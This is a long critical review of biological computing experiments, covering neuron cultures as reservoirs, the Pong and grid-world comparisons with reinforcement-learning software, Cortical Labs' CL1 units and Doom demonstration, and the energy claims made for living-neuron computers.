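The comparison isn't fair to the baseline. The researchers corrupted the recorded spike counts after the organoids had responded to a clean signal, so the test measures how well the classifier copes with damaged numbers. Three organoids give the classifier three separate versions of each letter, and if one version is damaged, the others can make up for it. A fair baseline would have three copies of the pulse settings, each damaged separately. Corrupting the sensor data before it reached the organoids would test the more interesting claim, that the tissue itself can cope with noisy touch signals.

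### Points, bars and digits

In *Neuro-Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing*, Ciampi, Iannello and colleagues (2026) used flat cultures of mouse neurons on a chip with 4,096 electrodes. They stimulated electrodes in the shape of a pattern and counted spikes elsewhere on the chip, repeating each pattern more than 20 times. Each digit task took nine sessions, and the handwritten-digit task used 200 images from MNIST, a standard dataset. For comparison, they built an artificial reservoir of 4,096 randomly connected units and added noise modelled on the cultures' spontaneous activity.

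| Patterns | Living network | Artificial reservoir | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four single points | 98% | 82% | 25% |
| Four bars at different angles | 92% | 98% | 25% |
| Ten digits as on a digital clock | about 71% | similar | 12% |
| Handwritten digits | 33–37% | similar for some digits | 9% |

(The last two chance levels come from responses that the team had scrambled across the electrodes.)

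The living network clearly beat the artificial one only on the single points. Ciampi and colleagues attribute this to how they added noise, because in the artificial reservoir the noise fell directly on the few positions that mattered. They regard the artificial reservoir's performance as roughly an upper limit for the living one's.

The group does not report how accurate a linear readout of the raw patterns would be, but for the first three tasks it would be 100 per cent, because every class is a single fixed pattern. The readout can store each pattern as a template and pick the best match, allowing for how many electrodes each pattern uses. A score of 71 per cent therefore means that passing the patterns through the culture made the readout wrong nearly three times in ten. The group's first paper, *From Neurons to Computation* (2025), claims that living networks produce features that improve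 the accuracy of pattern recognition, but for fixed patterns like these, such features cannot improve on the raw input.

Handwritten digits are a better test because no two are quite alike. A linear classifier trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images gets about 90 per cent right. It would do worse if trained on only 160 shrunken images, as here, but probably still much better than 37 per cent.

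It is also unclear how much the network's internal connections contributed. The clock digits were easiest to read from the first 5 milliseconds after the pulse, and the handwritten ones from the first 10. Including later activity made the readout worse. According to the team, the earliest spikes come from neurons directly connected to the stimulated site, before activity spreads to the rest of the network. If so, the readout relied mostly on the direct effect of the pulses, and the prolonged response that gives a reservoir its memory interfered with it.

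The first few milliseconds are also when stray current from the electrodes is strongest. Its pattern depends on which electrodes pulse, so any current left in the recording would reveal the digit even without the cells. The team ignored the area around the stimulated electrodes and removed signals that were too large or too broad to be spikes. Running the same patterns on a chip without cells would show whether these steps removed enough of it.

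### Living logic gates

A logic gate takes two inputs, each on or off, and gives one output. Liu and colleagues describe work by Küchler and colleagues in which neurons from the hippocampus, guided into a pathway with two inputs and one output, behaved as an OR gate or a NAND gate. An OR gate is on if at least one input is on, and a NAND gate is off only if both are on. The "on" and "off" inputs differed in the strength or rate of their pulses, so "off" could be a weak or slow train of pulses rather than silence.

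Both gates are easy in the sense of the earlier example. A linear readout of the raw inputs can produce OR by checking whether x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5, and NAND by checking whether it is below 1.5. Engineers can build any digital circuit by connecting NAND gates, but doing this with living gates would require the output of one to drive another. The harder function, "exactly one", would need such a connection because it is on only when OR and NAND are both on.

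Reliability then becomes the main difficulty. If each gate gave the correct output 95 per cent of the time, all 20 gates in a chain would be correct only about 36 per cent of the time. Ordinary chips chain far more gates with hardly any errors.

### Where the learning takes place

The clock-digit experiments show most directly that what these systems learn is stored in the readout. When Ciampi and colleagues trained the readout on the first day and used it unchanged afterwards, accuracy fell to 46 per cent on the second day and 37 per cent on the third. When they trained a new readout each day, accuracy stayed around 70 per cent. The cultures' responses still distinguished the digits, but the responses had changed, so the old weights no longer fitted. *From Neural Activity to Computation* (2025), an earlier paper on the same task, states that cultures can serve as reservoirs "even without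 considering plasticity or learning mechanisms".

Brainoware is a partial exception. The review *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control* describes organoid reservoirs as networks with fixed weights, but Cai and colleagues call theirs adaptive. According to *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, its speech recognition accuracy rose from about 51 per cent to 78 per cent after training. The training was repeated stimulation, without feedback on whether its answers were right. A drug that blocks plasticity prevented the improvement, so the cells had probably changed.

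Even so, the organoid had reached 51 per cent, four times the chance level, before this training. The later gain resembles what Isomura's group found with mixed signals, where cultures became more selective through exposure alone. This gain doesn't show that the organoid learned who was speaking, because only the readout received the speakers' names. The change might not even be specific to voices. To find out, researchers could stimulate a second group of organoids with the same number of pulses in scrambled patterns, then train a readout on their responses to the recordings. They could also run logistic regression, the method Brainoware used for its readout, on the original pulses to show how much the organoid had added to begin with.

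Brainoware's other task was to predict a chaotic sequence called the Hénon map. In its usual form, each value follows from the two before it:

next = 1 − 1.4 × (current)² + 0.3 × (previous)

This tests a reservoir well, because a linear readout of the current value cannot produce the square or the previous value. The review *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* reports a regression score of 0.82 for Brainoware on this kind of prediction. On the usual definition, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The organoid's response therefore seems to have supplied a usable nonlinearity and a brief memory. The cells don't have to learn the sequence to supply either one, and a program that stores one number and squares another can predict the sequence exactly.

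## Comparisons with machine learning on the same task

A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given level of performance. Cortical Labs has compared the sample efficiency of living cultures and software on Pong and on the grid world in which a simulated agent follows a smell to food. On both tasks, the cultures outscored the software after the same small amount of experience, but the software overtook them on Pong when it could play for longer. The results on both tasks depend on what information the software received and how it was allowed to learn. The grid-world result also depends on how the team selected the cultures' best recordings.

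### How the software learns

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. A deep Q-network, or DQN, uses an artificial neural network to estimate a value, Q, for each action in each situation. This value is the reward the program can expect from then on if it takes that action, with later rewards counting for less. After each move, training compares the estimate with a target:

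target = r + γ × (highest Q in the next situation)

Here r is the reward just received and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose the program's estimated value for moving the paddle up is 0.20. It moves the paddle up, receives no reward, and reaches a situation where the best action has an estimated value of 0.60. With γ at 0.95, the target is 0.57, so training adjusts the network's weights to move the 0.20 estimate a little closer to 0.57. Over many such steps, credit for a hit spreads back to the moves that made it possible. The weights start out random and each change is small, so a DQN usually needs a lot of play before it does well.

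A standard DQN makes up for some of this by storing its moves in a replay buffer and training repeatedly on random samples of them. Another common approach adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, but according to *Embodied Synaptic Plasticity With Online Reinforcement Learning*, these methods also learn mostly from stored stretches of play rather than after every move.

### What counts as equal experience

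Giving a culture and a DQN the same number of interactions can still favour either one. A programmer can run the DQN thousands of times before the contest to find settings that suit a short game, but can't return a culture to an earlier state. The DQN can also learn from the same move many times by storing it in a replay buffer.

The cells do not start from nothing. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025), a review partly written by Cortical Labs staff, compares biological and artificial networks and lists "evolutionary pre-training" among the data that biological networks need. A flat culture has lost the wiring of a brain, but its neurons still have the inherited machinery for changing their synapses. This matters little to an engineer who only wants a controller that learns quickly, but it makes an untrained DQN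 a poor comparison for anyone who concludes that neurons learn by a better method.

### Seventy rallies of Pong

Forough Habibollahi, Brett Kagan and others presented an early version of the Pong comparison at a workshop in 2022. Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues (2024) followed with a preprint, *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency*. The published version is *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, by Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025). The researchers used 174 sessions with human neurons and 110 with mouse neurons. They compared the cultures with a DQN and two algorithms that adjust action probabilities, A2C and PPO. A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so each training run lasted 70 rallies. They trained each algorithm 150 times from different random starting weights.

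The programs received the game in one of three formats:

- **Image:** the difference between the two latest frames, each 40 by 40 pixels.
- **Paddle and ball:** the difference between the two latest sets of coordinates for the ball and the two ends of the paddle.
- **Ball only:** the ball's height, in eight steps, and its distance.

The preprint's supplementary tables give the averages. The table below shows all the programs with image input, and the best of the rest.

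| Player | Hits per rally, minutes 0–5 | Hits per rally, minutes 6–20 | Serves missed, minutes 6–20 | Long rallies, minutes 6–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cultures | 0.651 | 0.854 | 49.3% | 10.4% |
| Mouse cultures | 0.716 | 0.852 | 50.2% | 12.0% |
| DQN, image | 0.709 | 0.738 | 50.1% | 10.2% |
| A2C, image | 0.705 | 0.738 | 50.3% | 10.0% |
| PPO, image | 0.716 | 0.709 | 53.3% | 8.5% |
| A2C, ball only | 0.771 | 0.777 | 52.5% | 12.7% |

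In the later period, the cultures returned about 46 per cent of balls, while the nine combinations of program and input format returned between 41 and 44 per cent. Only the cultures significantly increased their hits per rally. The players differed less on the other measures. Cultures missed about as many serves as DQN and A2C with image input, and A2C with ball-only input had significantly more long rallies than the human cultures.

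The standard errors for hits per rally match those from a test that treats each minute of play as a separate observation, which turns 174 sessions into about 2,600 data points. Minutes from the same session are probably similar, so the p-values are probably too small. The advantage is still large enough that it is unlikely to be due to luck.

Khajehnejad and colleagues also report a "relative improvement" of 82 per cent for human cultures and 22 per cent for PPO with image input. PPO's average score fell from 0.716 to 0.709, but its relative improvement is positive because the measure averages percentage changes. If one run doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 and another halves from 0.8 to 0.4, the changes of +100 and −50 per cent average +25 per cent, although the average score hasn't changed. Calculated from the group averages, the human cultures improved by 31 per cent and the mouse cultures by 19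 per cent.

### What the software could see

The electrodes signaled the ball's position relative to the paddle. An "up" response to one group of electrodes and a "down" response to another would be enough to play well. None of the software formats provided the programs with this information so directly.

The ball-only format was meant to match the cells' input most closely, but it left out the paddle's position, which a program needs to determine which way to move. The paddle-and-ball format, at least as both versions of the paper describe it, gives the program only the change in coordinates, which shows how the ball and paddle are moving but not where they are. For example, a ball that moves one pixel up and one to the right produces the same change anywhere on the court. The image format does show where the ball is, but subtracting one frame from the next erases a paddle that has stayed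 still.

The researchers stress that the cells had only eight input sites, while the image given to the software contained 1,600 pixels, and they treat this as a handicap for the cells. It could equally be an advantage, because the encoding had already subtracted the paddle's position from the ball's, which the software had to learn to do. A fair test would give a small network the same eight-way signal of the ball's position relative to the paddle, along with the ball's distance.

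The software did learn with enough play. In the preprint, all three programs with image input improved over the course of 11,000 rallies. In the published version, they trained for tens of thousands of rallies and passed the cultures' final level on all three measures. The cultures could not have built on such long training, since in the original experiment they seemed to start over in every session. The result therefore applies only to the first 70 rallies, when the software had barely begun to learn.

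The researchers built an agent based on active inference, Friston's account of acting to make input predictable. It tracked 37 ball distances, eight ball heights and eight paddle heights, or 2,368 combinations. Even over 70 rallies, the agent improved significantly when it had a memory of seven past steps, and it did about as well as the human cultures, sometimes better. It did not improve with a memory of three. The researchers nevertheless conclude that cultures offer a path to sample-efficient learning "unachievable by current silicon-based approaches alone", although their own agent is evidence against that. They also acknowledge that they left out other methods designed to learn from less experience, including programs that build a model of the game and plan with it.

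The published version adds an analysis of how the cultures changed. The researchers chose 30 representative channels from the 1,024 recorded and measured how closely their activity was correlated. The correlations strengthened between the first and last two minutes during play, but not at rest. As in the original study, cultures at rest received no pulses, so the difference may reflect stimulation rather than learning. The recordings at rest were also shorter, lasting ten minutes compared with twenty for play.

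### The grid-world contest

Khajehnejad and colleagues suggested that cultures, unlike reinforcement-learning programs, arguably need no fine-tuning. The later grid-world study by Zhou and colleagues suggests that they do. It searched 1,296 encodings with 26 cultures, over about 4,000 hours of play, and found 12 encodings that the team considered reliable.

The team first tested all the combinations of settings on 16 mixed cultures of cortical and hippocampal neurons, in games of 30 moves. They then tested 64 combinations on ten new cultures of cortical neurons, running each combination four times. Five of these cultures played a single game of 150 moves, and the other five played five episodes of 30 moves with two minutes' rest in between. The best settings used stronger but shorter pulses and a top rate of 40 to 80 pulses per second.

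The team compared the best-scoring cultures with the best-scoring DQNs, taking the same top percentage of each. The cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the DQNs in the single long game and 1.25 times as much over the five episodes. The DQNs needed at least four times as many episodes to match the cultures. With up to 1,000 episodes, the DQNs levelled off at around 75% of the maximum score.

The difference between five episodes (150 moves) and twenty (600 moves) is small in absolute terms. At the final settings, each move took 6 or 12 seconds, including feedback, so playing 450 fewer moves saved roughly 45 to 90 minutes. The cultures had taken about three months to grow. A computer can simulate 600 moves almost instantly. Sample efficiency matters more when each move is slow or expensive, as it is for a robot that can break.

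### How little there was to learn

The sensor already tells the agent which way to go. A program with these three rules would find the food without any learning:

1. If the smell is strongest to the left, turn left.
2. If it is strongest ahead, move forward.
3. Otherwise, turn right.

Two squares chosen at random on a six-by-six grid are about four moves apart on average. Allowing for a few turns, a program following the rules should reach roughly five pieces of food in 30 moves. The team counts an action as correct whenever it matches the sensor reading, so the program would also score 100 per cent on that measure, compared with 53 per cent for the best cultures.

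It is unfair to compare the rules with the cells or the DQN as learners, because neither the cells nor the DQN knew at the start what the readings meant. But the rules show how small the problem is, since three readings and three actions allow only 27 possible rule sets. The obvious learning program would keep a table of nine values, one for each combination of reading and action. Zhou and colleagues deliberately avoided rules and tables, arguing that these do not capture the learning dynamics of neural networks. That is a reason to include a DQN, but not to leave out the simpler program when measuring how quickly software can learn this task.

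The DQN was very restricted, with eight hidden units and no replay buffer, so it used each experience only once. The team did this to match the cells, and tried about 9,500 combinations of settings to find good ones for a short game. But leaving out the replay buffer removed the standard way of learning more from limited experience. The match was also inexact, because living tissue stays active during a two-minute rest and may keep changing, while the DQN does nothing.

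The game's scoring probably held the cells back. Reaching food earned 2 points and hitting a wall lost 0.2. Any other move earned the change in the strength of the smell, which depends only on distance from the food. Turning on the spot doesn't change that distance, so, as the game is described, a correct turn earned nothing and brought the same irregular pulses as a mistake. A DQN can learn that a turn that earns nothing now leads to a reward on the next move, but the setup didn't help the cells learn this. This may be why they improved mainly at moving forward.

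### Could picking the winners produce the rise?

The rise from 39 to 53 per cent correct comes from the best 1 per cent of recordings, which the team identified by their scores. A group chosen this way would score above average even if the recordings differed only by chance.

The published percentages for this group are all multiples of 1/392, which fits 14 recordings with 28 scored moves in each episode. With 64 settings, four runs and five cultures, the experiment would have produced about 1,280 recordings to choose from. The group might be the 14 best of these, or it might include every culture from the few best runs.

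Statistics gives a simple rule for what selection does to each episode, if scores follow a bell curve:

expected gain in episode k = 2.67 × cov(xₖ, S) / sd(S)

Here xₖ is the share of correct actions in episode k, S is the score used for ranking, cov is how strongly the two vary together, and sd is the standard deviation of S. The average score of the top 1 per cent is 2.67 standard deviations above the overall average. Selection raises the share of correct actions more in episodes that contribute more to differences in the ranking score.

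The rule gives different patterns for different kinds of luck. The team ranked recordings by reward, but for simplicity the first three rows of the table rank them by correct actions.

| Source of the best 1 per cent | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves, ranked on all five episodes | 44% | 44% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Aimless drift, ranked on all five episodes | 36% | 39% | 41% | 42% | 42% |
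| Random moves, ranked on the last episode | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 57% |
| Actual cultures | 39% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 53% |

In the first row, luck is independent from move to move. Selection then raises the results of every episode equally, to an average above the cultures' 40 per cent, so the cultures' average is not evidence of learning. However, this kind of luck does not produce a rise over successive episodes.

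The second row assumes that each culture's accuracy drifts at random from one episode to the next, scaled to give the cultures' actual average. Wagenaar and colleagues found plenty of drift in untrained cultures. Because drifting cultures move further apart over time, later episodes have more influence on which ones rank highest. The top cultures then appear to improve even though the cultures as a whole do not. The bottom cultures should likewise appear to get worse, and the bottom 1 per cent did fall from 21 to 16 per cent correct. Zhou and colleagues interpret this fall as biological adaptation in a direction that did not help with the task. The difference between the two groups' slopes is highly significant, but selection among drifting cultures would produce such a difference without any learning.

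This simple drift doesn't explain the whole pattern. It would produce an early, gradual rise to about 42 per cent, but the cultures stayed near chance for most of the session and then jumped to 53 per cent. With 392 moves, chance variation in one episode should be only 2 or 3 percentage points, or somewhat more if successive moves are related. The third row comes closest to the observed figures, but it assumes that the team ranked recordings on their last episode, whereas the paper describes a score totalled over the whole game. If the team ranked on the total, the late jump is the best sign of a real change in the cells. The team plans to release its data and code, which should show how it ranked the recordings.

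### What the shuffled decoding can and cannot test

When the team reassigned the three motor regions to the wrong actions, the rise disappeared. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it doesn't answer the worry about selection.

There are six ways to assign three regions to three actions. On any move, one region wins and one action is correct, and exactly two of the six assignments connect them. The six accuracies therefore always add up to 2, whatever the cells do. If the true assignment scores T, the average of the five wrong ones is

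(2 − T) / 5

In the fifth episode T was 0.528, so the average of the others had to be 0.294, the figure the team reports. This average has to fall when T rises, so recordings of random spikes that happened to score 53 per cent would pass the same test.

A shuffled comparison could still work if the team repeated the selection for each wrong assignment. It could pick the recordings that score best under that assignment and check whether their scores also rise. If they rise as much as those of the recordings selected under the correct assignment, selection is enough to explain the result.

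### The no-cell dishes and the repeat in other cultures

The dishes without neurons are good evidence that stray current did not produce the cultures' scores, but they don't show whether selecting lucky results raised those scores. In most of these dishes, accuracy was the same in every episode. A decoder that receives hardly any spikes probably repeats the same action, so there are few lucky results to select. A test for selection needs activity that varies without learning. The team had such activity in its simulated random spikes and its replays of spontaneous activity, and the cultures scored 3.6 and 5.6 times as much as the replays in the two versions of the game. But the tables of correct actions by episode omit these baselines.

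In its strongest reply, the team reports that it applied the best settings to different cultures in different sessions and that "learning was reproduced". Luck in one set of recordings should not carry over to another. But the paper gives no separate figures for this repeat, so readers cannot tell how large the rise was or whether the team again looked only at the best recordings.

The 12 final settings offer some indirect support. They are all the combinations of three maximum pulse rates, two pulse widths and two speeds of play, with everything else fixed. If 12 of the 64 settings had scored best by chance, they would normally be scattered across the range. Unless the team chose the values first and the combinations afterwards, the cultures' scores seem to have depended on the settings in a regular way. But a good setting could also raise scores through a fixed response, without any learning.

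The timing of the rests raises another difficulty, which the team partly acknowledges. Cultures rested for two minutes both between episodes and between trials. Learning can build up over five episodes only if it survives a two-minute rest, but then some of it could also carry over into the next trial, where the settings are different. The cells might have to relearn whenever the encoding changes, but testing that would require running the same setting twice in a row.

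The team could run a cleaner test with the existing recordings. They ran each setting four times, so they could choose the best settings from two of the runs and plot all the recordings from the other two. Luck in the first pair would not carry over to the second, so a rise in the second pair would be much better evidence that the cultures had learned. Comparing that rise with the improvement of a nine-value table trained on the same 150 moves would show whether the cultures had learned quickly.

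## Commercial systems, the Doom demonstration and energy use

Two companies sell access to living human neurons for computing. Cortical Labs sells the CL1, the unit used in the grid-world experiments, and rents it out over the internet. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents out brain organoids. Both advertise very low energy use, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much useful work either system does per unit of energy.

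### What is on sale

HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research* gives the CL1's launch price as $35,000, or $20,000 per unit in a rack of 30. Remote use of one unit cost $300 a week, or about $1,300 a month. CNews' *Создан робот на основе искусственных человеческих нейронов* (2026) gives $2,200 a month.

In *Introducing the CL1*, Cortical Labs promises to keep the cells alive for up to six months. Its founder, Hon Weng Chong, says in Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells* that the company has kept cells alive for 500 days but has to replace the tubing every five to six months. The purchase price would cover more than two years' rent at $300 a week, so a buyer has to expect to replace the cells several times before owning becomes cheaper than renting. Futurism's *Spine Chilling* reports that the company needs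 about a week to prepare its machines for each job.

FinalSpark's service, the Neuroplatform, offers universities one user account and four shared organoids from $1,000 a month, plus a $1,000 set-up fee, with free access for selected projects (*Instant Access to Human Neurons*). The price was $500 a month when Tom's Hardware covered the launch in *Human brain organoid bioprocessors now available to rent for $500 per month*. FinalSpark's own paper on the platform, *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024), reports that the organoids live for more than 100 days. Liu and colleagues used the Neuroplatform for their Braille experiment.

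Cortical Labs says that about 40 laboratories, companies and individuals own a CL1 or pay for remote access, and that 4,000 people are on a waiting list, according to Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri*. Known users include the Honda Research Institute Europe, the Dresden group that sorted handwritten digits, and Sasitharan Balasubramaniam's laboratory at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. Balasubramaniam's group reported in a September preprint that the CL1 responds nonlinearly and keeps a brief trace of past input, both of which a reservoir needs. The group also used a CL1 to play the racing game Mario Kart, and says that in an unpublished follow-up the CL1 still remembered the game after training on other tasks. But in reservoir computing the software can store the Mario Kart weights and reload them, so the cells only have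 to keep responding as before. Such stable responses would still be useful, since Ciampi and colleagues found that their own weights went out of date within a day.

Cortical Labs opened a site in Melbourne with 120 CL1 units in March 2026, and by April anyone could sign up for its cloud service. A second site followed in Singapore, where the National University of Singapore's medical school showed guests a rack of 20 units on 6 August (NUS Medicine, 2026). The university grows the neurons, and the data centre operator DayOne provides capital. The partners have discussed expanding to as many as 1,000 units. According to Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026), the technology is "years or decades away" from challenging mainstream computing.

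### How many neurons are in a unit?

Information Age puts the number of neurons in each culture at around 200,000. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) puts it at 800,000 and so gives a total of 16 million for the Singapore rack, about as many as in a frog's brain. Schottlender and colleagues also give 800,000 for the culture they used from Dresden.

The company's best figure is in the methods of the grid-world study, where Zhou and colleagues seeded 200,000 neurons on each chip for their mixed cultures. For the cultures with only cortical neurons, they left out the half that wasn't cortical, which suggests 100,000. Some seeded cells will have died before testing. The larger figure of 800,000 may describe capacity, since Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that a unit can house about that many neurons but that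 200,000 played the game. Data Center Dynamics' *Australian startup Cortical Labs unveils world's first commercial biological computer* attributes the larger figure to the older Pong system, so it may have come from there instead. If the Singapore units hold 200,000 each, the rack has 4 million neurons.

Whichever figure is right, the software exchanges information with the culture through only about 60 usable electrodes in each unit, so the dispute matters less for computing than it might seem.

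### How the cells played Doom

Doom is a 1993 video game in which the player walks through corridors and shoots enemies. In late 2025 Cortical Labs gave outside developers early access to its cloud service, including at a hackathon with Stanford University. The company says one of these developers, the independent researcher Sean Cole, got a culture to play Doom within days, and it released a video in February 2026. The character found and shot some enemies but died often. Cortical Labs compares the culture's play to that of a beginner who has never seen a computer.

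Cole's code is public, and the documentation of the project, DOOM Neuron, describes two machines. An ordinary computer runs the game and the machine learning, while the CL1 handles the cells. Each move goes through these steps:

1. The computer takes the pixels on the screen and the distances to nearby objects.
2. An artificial neural network, the encoder, converts them into the frequency and strength of pulses for several groups of electrodes.
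3. The CL1 delivers the pulses, counts the spikes that follow and sends the counts back.
4. A second program, the decoder, turns the counts into a score for each action, such as moving, turning or shooting. The computer uses the scores to choose an action.

The computer also trains the encoder and decoder to earn more reward in the game, using PPO, one of the algorithms compared with the cultures at Pong. The cells receive predictable pulses after good moves and unpredictable ones after bad moves, as in the Pong experiment.

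The encoder, the cells and the decoder could all be learning. The encoder is the most important alternative to the cells as an explanation for any learning. In the grid-world study, a fixed formula turned the smell into a pulse rate, but here a network that can recognise an enemy on the screen learns which pulses to send. According to *Encoder decoder*, the encoder learns by default, and a comment in the code recommends leaving this on to get reasonable results.

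In Zhou and colleagues' notation, the action scores are d(b(e(x))), where e is the encoder, b is the culture and d is the decoder. If the cells only pass the pulses on, so that b(u) = u, the scores become d(e(x)), which is an ordinary artificial neural network. PPO can train such a network to play Doom without living cells. For example, the encoder could learn to stimulate one group of electrodes whenever an enemy is straight ahead, and the decoder could learn to shoot whenever cells near that group fire. Every shot would then depend on the culture, even though the culture had learned nothing.

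*The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) quotes a line in the code stating that the CL1 "performs NO computation". This line describes the device's program, not its neurons. The program only relays pulses and spike counts.

### What happens without the spikes

To test the cells' contribution, Cole built in one mode that replaces every spike count with zero and another that replaces the counts with random numbers. He reports that the system learned nothing in either mode. Buntz writes that the game still plays under these conditions, which is compatible with Cole's report because a game can keep running without the player improving.

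The tests show that the system needed something recorded by the chip, but not that the cells learned. Cole says that the version in the video used a linear decoder without a constant term, so if all the spike counts are zero, every action gets the same score. With random counts, the decoder can at most learn to favour some actions all the time. In both cases the decoder receives no information about the game, so no system could learn to aim. If copper wires replaced the culture, the software could learn to play through them, and it would fail both tests in the same way once zeros or random numbers replaced the counts.

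The tests also don't show that the information passed through living cells, because replacing the counts removes the effect of any stray current along with the real spikes. This problem could be worse here than in Pong, because PPO rewards the encoder and decoder for using any reliable path between them. Running the full training on a chip with nutrient fluid but no cells would test whether stray current alone can carry the information.

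Scientific American reports that the cells and software together outperformed the algorithm on its own, which would be stronger evidence, but it does not describe the comparison. If "on its own" means that the decoder received zeros or random numbers, the encoder's output never reached the decoder. A fair comparison would connect the same encoder directly to the same decoder.

Cole has two better arguments. He points out that the cells change with experience, so the same pulses can produce different spikes later in training. He also says the reward kept rising in tests with the encoder frozen. That result makes it less likely that the encoder did all the learning, but the decoder may still have been adapting to the culture, as in reservoir computing. To show that the cells learned, he would have to freeze both the encoder and the decoder and check whether play still improved, then repeat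 the test with feedback unrelated to success.

Buntz also quotes Cole's remark that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning it takes over the choice of actions. Cole was writing about an optional, more complex decoder, and he suspected that random spikes from a simulator had caused the problem. The remark is a fair warning about the design, but it doesn't describe the version in the video.

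Cortical Labs presented the demonstration as a video with public code, and no peer-reviewed paper on it appears to have followed. For comparison, a program called *tiny-doom-defender* has 1.1 million adjustable numbers and plays one Doom scenario in real time on an ordinary processor. It killed an average of 23 enemies per game over 1,000 games. The scenario may differ from Cole's, so this result doesn't settle whether the program plays better than the demonstrated system, but it shows that a small program can play the game.

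### How much power the units draw

Zhou and colleagues measured the power use of 67 CL1 units over two days. The median was 22.7 watts, and 98 per cent of the readings lay between 10.6 and 25.5 watts. Cortical Labs has also quoted figures of 25 and 30 watts.

Twenty units at the median would draw 454 watts. DataCentreNews UK's *Cortical Labs CL1 commercial milestone after AUD $245k grant* (2026) gives the company's figure for a 20-unit rack as about 600 watts. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, gives 800 to 1,000 watts for a full rack. Stan's figure may be for a 30-unit rack, the size the company originally offered. Data Center Dynamics gives 850 to 1,000 watts for a single unit, but this is almost certainly the figure for a rack.

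Chong has said the CL1 uses less energy than a handheld calculator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers*. That can't be true of the whole unit, since a solar calculator runs on less than a thousandth of a watt.

Zhou and colleagues set their measurement beside a workstation with a graphics processor, which draws around 600 watts. Stan and IO+ mention AI racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts. These comparisons tell a data centre operator how much electricity and cooling to provide, but not which machine is more efficient. Efficiency depends on the energy used for a given piece of work:

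energy per task = power × time per task

Energy efficiency depends on how much computing a system does as well as how much power it draws. A 10-watt lamp draws less than half as much power as a CL1 but does no computing. If an AI rack draws 100 times as much power as a rack of neurons but does 1,000 times as much work in the same time, it uses a tenth of the energy per task.

The energy use of neurons and chips can be compared by counting the joules (watts multiplied by seconds) each system needs to reach the same score on the same task. This requires no theory of how the neurons compute. Zhou and colleagues argue that a fair comparison isn't possible yet, because engineers often rate chips by arithmetic operations per watt, while neurons do not perform arithmetic in separate steps and nobody knows exactly how they compute. They are right about operations per watt, but their objection doesn't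 rule out comparing joules per task.

The energy total should also include the ordinary computers that do part of the work. In the Doom demonstration, a separate machine ran the game, the encoder and the decoder, using power in addition to the CL1's. Cortical Labs advertises that the CL1 needs no external computer, which may be true for simple experiments.

### Why the brain's 20 watts does not carry over

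The usual argument for biological computing is that the human brain runs on only about 20 watts. Feng Guo, whose group built Brainoware, told Scientific American that a silicon system with similar computing ability would need at least a million times as much power. FinalSpark has claimed a million-fold energy advantage over digital processors for its Neuroplatform.

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so its 20 watts comes to roughly 0.23 billionths of a watt per neuron. At that rate, 200,000 neurons would use

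200,000 × 0.23 × 10⁻⁹ W ≈ 0.00005 W

The CL1 uses about half a million times as much power as its neurons do, so nearly all of its power must go to the parts around the cells, such as heating, pumps, sensors, amplifiers and a computer. It uses slightly more power than a whole brain but supports about 1/430,000 as many neurons.

The 20-watt figure also excludes the energy used by the rest of the body. The heart, lungs, gut and kidneys supply the brain with food and oxygen, remove its waste and keep it warm, and a resting person uses about 80 to 100 watts in total. A culture needs machines to do the same jobs. The culture also cannot be switched off between tasks, so keeping one alive in a CL1 for six months takes about 100 kilowatt-hours even if nobody uses it.

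Larger cultures could use less power per neuron, because a pump and heater for 800,000 cells need not draw four times as much power as those for 200,000. This is the best reason to expect efficiency to improve. But the brain's efficiency also depends on what its neurons do together, after years of development in an organised structure. A randomly connected layer with 60 electrodes might match the brain's energy use per neuron while doing far less useful work per neuron.

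### Energy per move in the grid world

In the grid-world task, a move and its feedback took 6 or 12 seconds at the best settings. At 22.7 watts, the CL1 used roughly 136 or 272 joules per move.

The rival DQN has one sensor reading as input, eight hidden units and three actions as output, so it needs 8 + 24 = 32 multiplications to choose a move and several times as many to learn from it. Suppose it runs on a microcontroller, the kind of small chip found in household appliances, which draws 0.05 watts and executes 50 million instructions per second. An allowance of 100,000 instructions per move for choosing, learning and updating the simulated grid is generous.

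| | CL1 with a culture | Chip kept on for the whole move | Chip, while computing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 22.7 W | 0.05 W | 0.05 W |
| Time per move | 6 s | 6 s | 0.002 s |
| Energy per move | 136 J | 0.3 J | 0.0001 J |

The culture uses about 450 times as much energy per move as the chip if the chip has to wait for the culture, and over a million times as much if the chip can work at its own speed. The figures for the chip are assumptions, and Zhou and colleagues presumably trained the DQN on a much larger computer. But even if the chip needed a hundred times as many instructions, its energy per move would be 0.01 joules.

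The cultures learn from fewer moves than the DQN but still use far more energy. Over 150 moves, a culture used at least 20,000 joules, not counting the rests between episodes. Even if the DQN needed a hundred times as many moves to reach the same score, the chip running it would use 1.5 joules. Testing all 9,500 of the DQN's settings once, for 150 moves each, would take about 143 joules, roughly what the culture used for one move. The search for good culture settings took over 4,000 hours of play and used at least 90 kilowatt-hours.

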